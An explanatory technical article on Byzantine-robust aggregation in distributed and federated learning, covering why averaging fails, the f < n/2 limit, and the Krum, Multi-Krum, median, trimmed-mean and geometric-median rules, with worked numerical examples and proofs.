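# Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation in distributed and federated learning

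## How machines train a model together, and why averaging fails

Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation methods train one machine-learning model on many machines when some of the machines may send wrong results. Usually, a central server collects an update from each of n workers, averages the updates and changes the model accordingly. A single faulty or hostile worker can push the average anywhere, so robust methods replace the average with a function proven to keep the harm bounded as long as at most f of the n workers misbehave. Most of the research dates from 2017 or later, but its definition of faulty behavior comes from distributed computing in the early 1980s, and much of its mathematics comes from robust statistics. The proofs also rely on assumptions about the honest workers, and much of the later dispute is about those assumptions.

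### The training loop

A model is a list of d numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on given examples. The gradient of the loss is a vector whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training consists largely of repeatedly moving the parameters a short distance in the direction opposite the gradient, which lowers the loss.

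Computing the gradient over a whole dataset before every step would be too slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch. The estimate is right on average, but each minibatch gives a somewhat different answer. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using four times as many examples halves it.

Even this estimate is expensive for a large model, but, as *Garfield* (2020), a description of a software system for robust training, points out, the work splits easily into parallel pieces. One round runs like this:

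1. The server sends the current parameters x to all n workers.
2. Each worker draws a minibatch, computes the gradient at x and returns it. Call the vector from worker i vᵢ.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F, the function that turns the n vectors into a single one.
4. The server replaces x by x − γF(v₁, …, vₙ), where γ is the step size, and the next round begins.

If every worker is honest and all draw from the same pool of data, the average is the obvious choice for F. *Holdout SGD* (2020) notes that averaging the gradients of N workers, each with a minibatch of B examples, has the same effect as one step on a single machine with a minibatch of NB. With 100 workers and 32 examples each, the minibatch is effectively 3,200 examples, and the averaged gradient is ten times less noisy than any one worker's.

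In federated learning, the workers, called clients, keep their own data. They may be phones, or hospitals that cannot share patient records. The server sends out the model, and each client trains it on its own data, often for several steps, and sends back only the change in the parameters. The data are usually heterogeneous, meaning that their distribution differs from client to client, so honest clients' updates would differ even without sampling noise. The server also cannot check a client's computation by repeating it, because it does not have the client's data.

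### What a Byzantine worker may do

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how the parts of a computer system can act together when some of them malfunction and give conflicting information to the rest. They compared the parts to generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". A Byzantine component can likewise fail in any way, including by falling silent, sending random bits, or sending whatever does the most damage.

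In distributed training, a Byzantine worker is one that may send the server any vector. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, list software bugs, network delays, biased local datasets and attackers among the causes. Faulty hardware is another. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, study faults in which a chip returns a wrong result without signalling an error. Some of these faults look like harmless numerical noise, while others corrupt the gradients and make the loss spike or diverge. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by the team behind Google's Gemini models that, at their scale, such events could affect training every one to two weeks. Because these faults are not deliberate, remedies that take less computation may be enough. In experiments on language models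 of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Altenbernd and colleagues limited the harm by flagging suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step.

The theory assumes something much worse than a bad chip. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, a preprint by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), gives the Byzantine workers full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and every vector that the honest workers propose, and lets them work together. Most of the field uses "Byzantine" to mean this kind of attacker. The attacker cannot alter honest workers' messages or tamper with the server, which everyone trusts. It also gains little by sending nothing, because the rounds are synchronous and the server can detect a missing vector. In Blanchard and colleagues' preprint, the server treats the missing vector as zero. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*,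 by Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), the server expels the worker and adjusts n and f.

The usual reason for assuming such a strong attacker is that a proof against the worst case also covers milder ones, such as a defective chip. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason. It considers federated systems in which each user also learns a personal model, and it assumes convex losses, which have no false minima for training to get stuck in. It proves that if a user can steer the shared model to a target by sending invented gradients that converge over time, the same user can bring the model as close to that target as desired by inventing only data and doing every computation honestly. Such a user could hand over the whole dataset for inspection and pass. Deep neural networks generally don't meet the proof's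 conditions, but the argument still applies when only a network's last layer is trained.

### One worker controls the average

Suppose that worker n wants the average to equal some vector u of its own choosing. It sends

vₙ = nu − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ₋₁).

When the server adds up the n vectors, the honest ones cancel and nu remains. Dividing by n gives u exactly.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and four honest workers send 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1, which sum to 8 and average 2. A malicious fifth worker can move the model just as far in the wrong direction by making the average of all five numbers −2. To do this, it sends 5 × (−2) − 8 = −18, which brings the total to −10. With d parameters, the worker repeats this calculation for each one.

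Weighting the workers unequally does not help. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one bad worker can control any linear combination λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ in which no weight is zero. It takes the result it wants, subtracts what the others contribute, and divides by its own weight. The server would have to know which worker is bad to set that weight to zero. Using more data does not help either. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) describes the same failure when each worker computes its gradient on all the data it holds instead of a minibatch. A hardware fault can also corrupt the average without any attacker. If it puts a single "not a number" value into one worker's vector, that entry of the average becomes "not a number" as well.

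When the server takes an average or a plain sum, the bad worker can use the formula with only a good estimate of what the others are about to send. Farhadkhani and colleagues built an attack in which the worker compares the two latest versions of the model, works out from the difference what the server must have added up in the last round, and subtracts its own share. This leaves the honest workers' total from the last round, which serves as a forecast of the next one because gradients change slowly. They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with one attacker against ten honest users holding 6,000 images each. The attacker moved the shared model towards one that gets every digit wrong, labelling each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2, and so on, with each 9 labelled as a 0.

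In the example with five numbers, −18 is so far from the other four values, all near 2, that anyone looking at the list would discard it. A rule that discards values by comparing them with the others is not linear, so the proof does not apply to it. Krum, the first such rule with a proved guarantee for distributed SGD, is based on this observation. The problem is hard because a bad worker can send a less obvious value than −18.

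### Why a majority vote does not work here

Long before anyone trained models this way, engineers handled faulty components by running the same computation on several processors, with the same input, and taking the majority output. Lamport and colleagues called this the only method they knew for building a reliable computer, apart from using reliable parts. They noted that it assumes all the nonfaulty processors produce the same output. If they do, a difference in even the last bit proves a fault. The same would hold for gradients. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) note in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that if n − f of the vectors are identical, they form a majority and any reasonable rule should return their common value, but they set this case aside as being of little interest.

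Honest workers do not all send the same update. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, attribute the differences to minibatch noise and data heterogeneity. The variance of the honest updates, or honest spread, is never zero in practice. Suppose that the four honest workers in the earlier example send 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1, and the fifth worker sends 1.7. That value could come from an honest worker that drew an unlucky minibatch, or from a hostile one that reduces the step slightly in every round. A rule strict enough to exclude a false value this close to the others would exclude honest workers too.

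Discarding outliers can do harm beyond lowering accuracy. In content moderation or language modelling, there may be no objectively right answer, and Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that discarding a user's data as an outlier can amount to silencing a minority.

Blanchard and colleagues considered restoring exact agreement through state machine replication, the standard technique for keeping identical copies of a program's state on several machines by applying the same changes to each. The workers could all agree on one sample of data, each compute the update from it, and compare results, but every worker would then be doing the whole job, which defeats the purpose of distributing it. Alternatively, the workers could vote on a proposed update without recomputing it, but they might then agree on a vector that a Byzantine worker made up, since the vote doesn't show that anyone computed the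 update from real data.

So an aggregation rule for training can give only a weaker guarantee than a vote. It can guarantee that its output is close to the average of the honest machines' gradients, where "close" is relative to how much those gradients differ from one another.

### Why f must be below n/2

Even this weaker guarantee is impossible once half the workers may be Byzantine. For example, with ten workers and f = 5, five may send +1 and the other five −1. The right answer is +1 if the first five are honest and −1 if the last five are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so a fixed rule gives the same output, which is at least 1 away from the right answer in one of them. If the workers send plus and minus one million instead, the possible error grows a millionfold, while the honest workers still agree exactly. Because the honest spread is zero, no multiple of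 it can bound the error.

Choosing the answer at random does not avoid this problem. The server would draw from the same distribution in both cases, so its expected error would still be at least half the gap in one of them. If f is larger than n/2, n − f of the attackers can imitate a second honest group, and the rest can send anything.

Liu and colleagues prove the limit in a similar way, using two workers whose loss functions have their lowest points slightly more than 2ε apart, so that no single answer lies within ε of both. Honest workers outnumber Byzantine ones by n − 2f, and Bareilles and colleagues show that even the best possible error bound has this difference in its denominator. A guarantee therefore weakens steadily as f approaches half of n. The breakdown point is the statistical term for the fraction of bad inputs at which the harm can no longer be bounded, and no aggregation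 rule has one above one half.

Lamport's generals face a stricter limit when they can send only unsigned messages. More than two thirds of them must be loyal, because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. A trusted server prevents this because each worker sends one vector, and only to the server. If the workers have no server and must communicate directly, Liu and colleagues can still run the server's algorithm with a protocol that forces each worker to send everyone the same vector, but then f must be below n/3.

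Everything here hangs on f, and f is an assumption that somebody makes before training starts. It limits how many workers are bad in any round and leaves open why they are bad or how bad they are. For unrelated hardware faults the assumption is easy to defend. If each of 100 workers fails independently in one round out of a hundred, more than five fail together in about one round in 1,900. (Over 100,000 rounds that still happens some fifty times, so f = 5 would be a little optimistic.)

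Some causes, however, affect many workers at once. The machines in a data centre usually run the same software, so an update to a numerical library might make 60 out of 100 workers compute gradients that are slightly wrong in the same way. By definition those 60 are Byzantine, although nobody attacked anything, and the 40 correct workers are now the outliers that a robust rule tends to discard. In open federated systems, an attacker can also create fake workers in large numbers. To show how widely people fabricate activity to bias algorithms, Farhadkhani and colleagues cite the roughly 6 billion fake accounts that Facebook alone reported removing in 2019. The server cannot tell from the vectors that f has been set too low, because a majority of workers that share a bug look exactly like an honest majority. The five workers at +1 could not be told from the five at −1 for the same reason.

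## 2017: Krum and the first guarantee

Krum updates the model with one of the n vectors instead of their average. The server compares the vectors and selects the one closest overall to its nearest neighbors. Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum in 2017 and named it after a Bulgarian khan of the late eighth century who attacked the Byzantine Empire. Earlier proofs of resilience had covered only models with a single parameter, or problems with a finite set of possible answers.

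### Choosing one vector

A simpler selection rule would output the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. *Brief Announcement*, a short conference version of the work by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, explains why two colluding workers can defeat this rule. Suppose five honest workers send 1.5, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, which average 2, and two Byzantine workers send −70 and −10. The −70 pulls the average of all seven numbers to −10, which is exactly what the other Byzantine worker sent. The average of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to them, so the server picks −10.

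The weakness comes from counting distances to vectors that are very far away. The server could instead examine every group of n − f vectors and keep the most compact one, which would leave remote vectors out. But with n = 51 and f = 12, it would need to examine about 159 billion groups in every round.

Krum gets a similar effect from pairwise distances:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
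2. For each vector vᵢ, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 other vectors nearest to vᵢ. The sum is the score of worker i.
3. It outputs the vector with the lowest score. If several workers tie, it takes the one with the lowest identification number.

In the example, n = 7 and f = 2, so each score uses three neighbors.

| Value sent | Three nearest values | Squared distances | Score |
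|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 | 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 1.9 | 2.0, 2.2, 1.5 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 2.0 | 1.9, 2.2, 2.4 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 2.2 | 2.0, 2.4, 1.9 | 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 | **0.17** |
| 2.4 | 2.2, 2.0, 1.9 | 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.45 |
| −10 (Byzantine) | 1.5, 1.9, 2.0 | 132.25 + 141.61 + 144 | 417.86 |
| −70 (Byzantine) | −10, 1.5, 1.9 | 3,600 + 5,112.25 + 5,169.61 | 13,881.86 |

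Krum outputs 2.2. That is not the honest average, but it is a value that an honest worker computed from data.

Byzantine workers cannot get a low score by sending similar gradients that are far from the honest ones. Each has at most f − 1 Byzantine neighbors, so its score must also include distances to at least n − 2f − 1 honest workers, which is two in this example. If both attackers sent −10, each would have one neighbor at distance zero, but its two honest neighbors would still add 274 to its score.

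The two attackers do better by sending values closer to the honest ones. If both send 1.6, the nearest values to each are the other 1.6, 1.5 and 1.9, at squared distances of 0, 0.01 and 0.09, for a score of 0.10. The lowest honest score is still 0.17, so Krum outputs 1.6, a value that no honest worker sent. The damage is small, since an honest worker sent 1.5, but the server would have done better against this attack with no defense, because the plain average of the seven numbers is 1.89.

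### Multi-Krum and the cost of computing distances

Krum discards the vectors of n − 1 workers in each round. Multi-Krum, a variant from the same group, computes the same scores but averages the m vectors with the lowest ones. Setting m = 1 gives Krum, and m = n gives plain averaging. With m = n − f = 5, Multi-Krum would keep exactly the honest values in the table and output 2.0. In the attack with two values of 1.6, it would keep both, along with 1.5, 1.9 and 2.2, and output 1.76.

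The original preprint by Blanchard and colleagues had a slower version of Multi-Krum, in which the server runs Krum, removes the selected vector from the list and repeats until it has m vectors. They sketched a proof for that version and left open whether a single round of scoring was equally safe. The single round later became standard. A technical report, *Supplementary proofs : AGGREGATHOR*, later proved a weak form of resilience for it, and Bareilles and colleagues, who knew of no earlier proof, bounded its worst-case error in 2026. Practitioners adopted Multi-Krum without waiting for these results, and Bareilles and colleagues cite several papers that prefer it to Krum. *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*, from the widely available federated learning framework Flower, implements Krum as a special case of the Multi-Krum class.

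Both rules spend most of their computing time on the pairwise distances. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 distances involves all d parameters, so the time grows as n²d. For 51 workers, the server computes 1,275 distances and processes about 25 times as many numbers as it would to take an average. This is slow for large n, but the time grows only in proportion to the size of the model. An older algorithm for approximate agreement among machines needs time of order nᵈ, which is tolerable for robots choosing a meeting point in two or three dimensions but impractical for a model with millions of parameters.

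### (α, f)-resilience

To prove anything about Krum, Blanchard and colleagues first had to decide what a good output is. Let g be the true gradient. Each honest worker sends an independent random vector with the same distribution as G, whose average value is g. The f Byzantine vectors may be anything and may depend on the honest ones. An aggregation rule F is (α, f)-resilient, for an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if its output satisfies two conditions wherever the Byzantine vectors stand in the list:

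- **The angle condition:** ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0.
- **The moment condition:** for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products E‖G‖^r₁ · … · E‖G‖^rₙ₋₁ whose exponents add up to r.

Here E is the average over the random choice of minibatches, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. When the server takes a small step of size γ against F, the loss falls on average by about γ⟨E F, g⟩, so the angle condition guarantees progress. If α = 30 degrees, for example, sin α is one half, so the average output must have a component along the true gradient at least half as long as g. As α approaches 90 degrees, the guaranteed progress approaches zero.

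The angle α comes from a ball of radius ‖g‖ sin α centered at the tip of g. Any vector from the origin into that ball makes an angle of at most α with g and satisfies the inequality. The inequality is weaker than requiring the average output to lie in the ball, because it restricts only the component along g. If g = (1, 0), an average output of (1, 10) satisfies it for every α, although it points 84 degrees away from g. The proof for Krum shows that the average output does lie in the ball.

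The moment condition is needed because real steps have finite size. A rule could point the right way on average and still occasionally output an enormous vector that throws the model far off. The condition bounds the typical size of the output, including the fourth power of its length, in terms of the size of honest gradients. The fourth power is included because the convergence proof tracks the fourth power of the parameters' distance from the origin to show that they stay bounded. The constants in the linear combination can be anything, so the condition rules out unbounded outputs without setting a particular limit on them.

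Both conditions are about averages. In any one round, an (α, f)-resilient rule may output a vector that makes the model worse.

### Krum's theorem

Honest gradients scatter around g. Write σ for the noise per coordinate, defined so that the average squared distance E‖G − g‖² equals dσ². The typical distance of an honest vector from the true gradient is then √d·σ. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum is (α, f)-resilient if

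2f + 2 < n and η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖,

where

η(n, f)² = 2 × [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

The angle is given by sin α = η(n, f)·√d·σ / ‖g‖.

The difficult case in the proof is the one where Krum selects a Byzantine vector, because such a vector can have any distribution at all. The argument gets around this by bounding its distance from honest vectors:

1. The selected Byzantine vector won, so its score is no higher than that of any honest vector.
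2. An honest vector has n − 1 others around it and counts n − f − 2 of them as neighbors, which leaves f + 1 outside. At most f of those can be Byzantine, so at least one is honest.
3. That honest outsider is at least as far away as every neighbor. Even the Byzantine neighbors of an honest vector are therefore no farther from it than some other honest vector is.
4. So distances between honest vectors bound every honest score, and through step 1 they also bound the winner's score.
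5. The winner has honest neighbors of its own. Since its total score is limited, it must lie near them, and hence near g.

The first hypothesis guarantees that there are honest neighbors for step 5. The proof divides by a lower bound on their number, n − 2f − 2, so this bound must be positive. The resulting limit on f is slightly stricter than the general limit of f < n/2. With 20 workers, f can be at most 8 instead of 9. The preprint left open whether the stricter limit was necessary.

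The theorem also assumes that every honest worker draws from the same distribution. It therefore does not cover federated learning with heterogeneous data.

### How little noise the theorem allows

The second hypothesis is a strong condition. For n = 51 and f = 12, it requires the true gradient to be more than 23 times as long as the typical error of an honest worker. Here n − f is 39 and n − 2f − 2 is 25, so the fraction is (12 × 37 + 144 × 38)/25 = 5,916/25 = 236.64. Adding 39 and doubling gives η² = 551.28, so η is about 23.5.

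Even that only keeps α below 90 degrees. To guarantee half of the gradient's length in the right direction, sin α must be one half, which requires a gradient 47 times as long as the noise.

Workers can reduce their noise with larger minibatches, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, but the noise falls only with the square root of the number of examples. If the noise from one example is as long as the gradient itself, each worker needs more than η² examples per round. For 51 workers the requirement grows quickly with f:

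| f | η(51, f) | Examples per worker, if one example's noise equals the gradient's length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | more than 102 |
| 5 | 12.7 | more than 160 |
| 12 | 23.5 | more than 551 |
| 20 | 53.5 | more than 2,857 |
| 24 | 176.7 | more than 31,206 |

The first row shows that the proof's bound is loose. With f = 0 every vector is honest, so Krum always outputs an honest gradient, yet the theorem still requires a gradient ten times as long as the noise. This is because the proof adds up an error for each honest vector that Krum might select, as if it had selected all of them. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for resilience but not necessary, and Krum may still be resilient when the condition is violated.

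The same slack makes the condition harder to meet as honest workers join. With 501 workers and still only 12 Byzantine ones, the Byzantine share falls from 24% to 2.4%, but η rises from 23.5 to 36. Averaging, by contrast, improves with every additional honest worker. Blanchard and colleagues listed reducing η among their open questions.

No fixed minibatch size satisfies the condition throughout training. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of the individual examples average to zero but are not themselves zero, so minibatch estimates still vary. As the model approaches the minimum, ‖g‖ shrinks while σ stays roughly constant, and η·√d·σ eventually exceeds ‖g‖. Each time ‖g‖ halves, the minibatch must be four times as large to maintain the guarantee.

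For example, a model with one parameter x might be trained to estimate the average of a population whose true average is 0 and whose standard deviation is 1, with a loss of (x − z)²/2 on each example z. The gradient on that example is x − z, so the true gradient is x and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for every x. If each worker averages over 100 examples, that standard deviation falls to 0.1. For n = 51 and f = 12, the theorem then applies only while x is more than 2.35 from the true average, which is more than two standard deviations of the data. Reducing that distance to 0.1 would take over 55,000 examples per worker in every round, enough for a single honest worker to estimate the average to within about 0.004 by itself.

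Blanchard and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes a smooth loss, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a loss that, far from the origin, slopes roughly back towards it. It also assumes that the noise condition holds at every point, with one fixed α. Under these assumptions the gradient converges to zero. But where the gradient is zero, the condition can hold only if the noise is zero too. They therefore read the theorem as a weaker claim, that training reaches a region where ‖g‖ ≤ η·√d·σ and the loss is "almost flat". Inside that region, Byzantine workers can exploit the honest workers' noise to bias Krum's choice of gradient. The severity of this problem depends on the region's size, which is large in the one-parameter example.

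High dimension adds a further problem. In the lecture slides *Robust Distributed Learning*, El Mhamdi points to the factor √d in the condition and observes that a cone of permitted directions becomes extremely wide when d is large. Krum measures only total distance. Honest noise spreads this distance over all d coordinates, but a Byzantine vector can be just as far from the others with its whole deviation in one coordinate. An attack from 2018 is based on this difference.

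### The experiments

*Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2020), a patent application for the method, describes the experiments in detail. They covered two tasks, spam filtering on the spambase dataset and digit recognition on MNIST. Both tasks used a small neural network with two hidden layers, and MNIST was also tested with a convolutional network, the usual type for images.

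In the first experiment, 20 workers trained the spam filter with minibatches of only three examples. The Byzantine workers sent random vectors instead of gradients, with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 200. When a third of the workers did this, averaging failed to converge, while Krum's error fell just as it had without an attack.

Without an attack, though, Krum learned more slowly than averaging, as one would expect from a rule that uses only one worker's gradient per round. Averaging the gradients of 20 honest workers makes the noise about 4.5 times smaller. Multi-Krum with m = n − f was about as fast as averaging when nobody attacked. With a third of the workers sending random noise, it did as well as averaging did without an attack.

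In the second, stronger attack, each Byzantine worker computed a very accurate estimate of the gradient from the whole dataset, then sent the opposite vector, scaled up to a large length. Blanchard and colleagues called these workers omniscient and made them 45% of the total. After 500 rounds, Krum under attack was as accurate as averaging without an attack for minibatch sizes of 20 or more. Multi-Krum gave similar results on the convolutional network.

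If this experiment also used 20 workers, 45% means nine were Byzantine, one more than the theorem allows. Krum's success can still be explained. With n = 20 and f = 9, each score uses nine neighbors, but a Byzantine worker has only eight other Byzantine workers to count. Even if all nine send the same vector, each of their scores must include at least one honest neighbor, which is very far away.

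The group also tried a mixture of Krum and averaging, which they called 1−p Krum. In round t the server averages with probability 1/t and uses Krum otherwise, to learn fast at first and become safer later. Without an attack, its speed was between those of Krum and Multi-Krum, and it resisted random noise about as well as Krum. It looks weak against a deliberate attacker. The server always averages in round 1, so a single malicious worker can set the model's parameters to any values it chooses. Over the first 500 rounds, the server would average about seven times.

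The 2017 NIPS conference accepted the paper by Blanchard and colleagues after three reviews. One reviewer knew of no earlier paper on this kind of fault tolerance in learning, but thought the experiments suited the subject poorly. The reviewer noted that the datasets were small enough for one machine and that the paper did not explain why it used minibatches of three. It also reported error after 500 rounds, which the reviewer considered early in training because even minibatches of 100 would add up to only 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST. The reviewer also objected that setting m to n − f assumes the server knows how many workers are Byzantine.

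Another reviewer voted against the paper and kept that vote after the rebuttal. The experiments used Spambase, which has 4,601 examples, and MNIST, which has 60,000. The reviewer considered the loss of accuracy without an attack unacceptable, and argued that nobody would use Krum unless they were certain that the task needed distributed computing and that at least a third of the machines would misbehave. The reviewer was wrong about the third, which was only the fraction used in the experiment, because a single hostile worker can make averaging fail. The objection to the lost accuracy was fair, however. Krum was slow, and in 2017 there was no proof for its faster version, which averages the m best-scored vectors.

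The reviewers said little about the attacks. A random vector with a standard deviation of 200 in each of 10,000 coordinates is about 20,000 long, and the reversed gradients were long by design, so a distance-based rule can easily reject both. The "omniscient" workers used their knowledge to compute the gradient accurately rather than to work out what Krum would accept. Neither attack was therefore adaptive, and neither resembled the two workers who send 1.6. El Mhamdi later acknowledged in the slides that experiments can never prove Byzantine resilience, although a successful attack does prove vulnerability.

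## 2018: Medians and trimmed means, one coordinate at a time

Krum treats each worker's update as a single point in d dimensions and accepts or rejects it whole. The server can instead treat each of the d parameters separately, as a list of n numbers, and use long-established statistical methods to estimate the middle of a list in which some entries are wrong. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied the two most familiar of these methods, the median and the trimmed mean, and proved that for models with few parameters they can come close to the best accuracy any method could reach. In the same year another group showed that rules like Krum, which use only the distances between whole vectors, let an attacker hide an enormous error in a single parameter.

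### Three robust averages on one example

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it received for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the point halfway between the two middle ones if n is even. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, it drops the b largest and the b smallest values and averages the other n − 2b, where b must be at least f. The geometric median, which Chen, Su and Xu used in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, keeps the vectors whole. It is the point z with the smallest total distance

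‖z − v₁‖ + ‖z − v₂‖ + … + ‖z − vₙ‖

to the vectors received. Squaring the distances would give the plain average instead. With only one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

Suppose that four honest workers and one Byzantine worker send these vectors:

| Worker | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 4 |
| E (Byzantine) | 88 | −62 |

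The honest average is (3, 3). With n = 5 and f = b = 1, the rules give:

| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (20, −10) | 21.4 |
| Krum | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 2) | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | (3.67, 2.33) | 0.9 |
| Geometric median | (3.22, 1.91) | 1.1 |

In the first coordinate, the sorted values are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 88, so the median is 3 and the trimmed mean is the average of 2, 3 and 6. In the second, the sorted values are −62, 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the median is 2 and the trimmed mean is the average of 1, 2 and 4. The coordinate-wise median is therefore (3, 2), which combines worker C's first coordinate with worker A's second and matches no vector that any worker sent. Krum outputs A's vector, which is farther from the honest average than any of the three new answers.

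If E multiplied its vector by 1,000, the median and the trimmed mean would not change. Every value that enters the trimmed mean lies within the range of the honest values. If a Byzantine value remains after trimming, at least b values lie above it. At most f − 1 of those are Byzantine, because the remaining value is itself one of the f, so at least one is honest. By the same argument, at least one honest value lies below it.

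Several rules are called "trimmed mean". *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) lists two variants that average the values nearest the median in each coordinate, one using the nearest n − f values and the other the nearest n − 2f. In the example, the n − f variant drops exactly the two numbers that E sent and recovers (3, 3), but it does this well only because E's numbers are so far from the others.

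The geometric median resists E because every vector pulls on it with the same force, regardless of distance. In a plain average, that force is proportional to the vector's distance from the result. Multiplying E's vector by 1,000 slightly changes the direction of its pull and moves the geometric median by less than 0.1.

A short argument makes this precise. Suppose that a fraction 1 − a of the vectors, more than half, lie within a distance r of the true gradient, and that the geometric median lies at a distance D from it. Now move z from the geometric median to the true gradient. Each good vector comes closer by at least D − 2r, and each bad one recedes by at most D. The move cannot reduce the total distance, which was already the smallest possible, so (1 − a)(D − 2r) ≤ aD. Rearranging gives

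D ≤ r × 2(1 − a)/(1 − 2a).

With 10% bad vectors the factor is 2.25, with 40% it is 6, and it grows without limit as a approaches one half.

Chen, Su and Xu divided the workers into k groups, averaged the gradients within each group to reduce the noise, and took the geometric median of the k averages rather than of the individual gradients. One Byzantine worker can spoil its whole group's average, so k must be larger than 2f. With 100 workers and f = 10, the server could form 25 groups of four, of which at least 15 would contain only honest workers. With more groups, the server can tolerate more Byzantine workers, but each group average is noisier. Chen, Su and Xu suspected that this trade-off came from their proof and might not be fundamental.

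The geometric median also has no general formula, so the server has to approximate it. The approximation error can grow with the length of the longest vector, which a Byzantine worker chooses. The proposed remedy is for the server to discard group averages above a certain length before approximating the median.

### The error rates

Yin and colleagues asked how accurate the final model can be, given a fixed amount of data. Each worker holds s examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution, and computes its gradient on all of them in every round. In the simplest case the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. For a small, fixed number of parameters, the distance between the trained model and the best one is then of the order

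- (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s for the median
- (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) for the trimmed mean.

The unit is the noise of a single example. The formulas leave out constant factors and logarithms.

The first term is the error that the Byzantine workers add. An honest worker's gradient has a typical error of 1/√s, since it averages s examples, and the attackers can move the result by a fraction f/n of that error. The second term is the ordinary sampling error from training on all ns examples, which would remain if every worker were honest. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and 400 examples each, both terms are 0.005. The total error is then about 0.01, which is about twice the error without attackers and about a fifth of the 0.05 error of a worker training alone.

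If the share of attackers stays the same, recruiting more workers reduces only the sampling error. With 10,000 workers, 1,000 of them Byzantine, the sampling error falls to 0.0005, but the error caused by the Byzantine workers remains 0.005. To reduce that error, each honest worker needs more data.

The median's extra term, 1/s, is a bias that exists even with f = 0. The median of the workers' gradients estimates the middle of their distribution, which differs from its average if the distribution is skewed. Averaging over s examples makes the distribution more symmetric but does not make it perfectly so. Take examples from an exponential distribution with average 1, in which small values are common and large ones rare. If each worker holds one example, the median over a huge number of workers is 0.69. With ten examples each it is about 0.97, and with 100 about 0.997. Adding workers does not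 bring it any closer to 1. The bias is no larger than the sampling error once s is at least as large as n, so the median suits a few workers with much data each better than millions of phones with a handful of examples. (On strongly skewed data, later researchers found, a median can make training fail with no attacker present.)

### Why no rule can do much better

Yin and colleagues also proved that, for any algorithm, there are problems on which the error is at least of the order (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns). Under these assumptions, therefore, no algorithm can always avoid the first term, which is the error added by the Byzantine workers. The trimmed mean matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and so does the median when s is at least of the order of n.

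The reason is that Byzantine workers can make two different values of the true gradient look the same to the server. Suppose the honest gradients follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, centered at either −0.14τ or +0.14τ. The two curves overlap except for about 11% of the area under each. If a tenth of all workers are Byzantine, they can fill in the part of the other curve that the honest gradients don't cover, so the server receives messages with the same distribution whichever center is correct. Its estimate must be off by at least 0.14τ in one of the two cases.

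The median does about equally well against the most obvious attack. If 10 of 100 workers send huge positive numbers, the median falls between the 50th and 51st smallest of the 90 honest values, about 0.14τ above their center.

### The assumptions, and many parameters

Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median requires gradients with bounded variance and bounded skewness. Their theorem for the trimmed mean also requires the probability of extreme gradient entries to fall at least exponentially with their size, because a trimmed mean averages most of the values and is more sensitive to rare large ones. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the server to know an upper limit on f so that it can choose b, and a limit that is much too high weakens the bound. Both theorems assume that all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution.

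The s examples stay the same throughout training, so attackers can steer the model towards parameter values at which the honest workers' examples happen to be misleading. Krum's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that workers draw fresh examples in every round. Here, the bound must hold at all possible parameter values at once, so the proof covers the parameter space with a fine grid, whose number of points grows exponentially with d.

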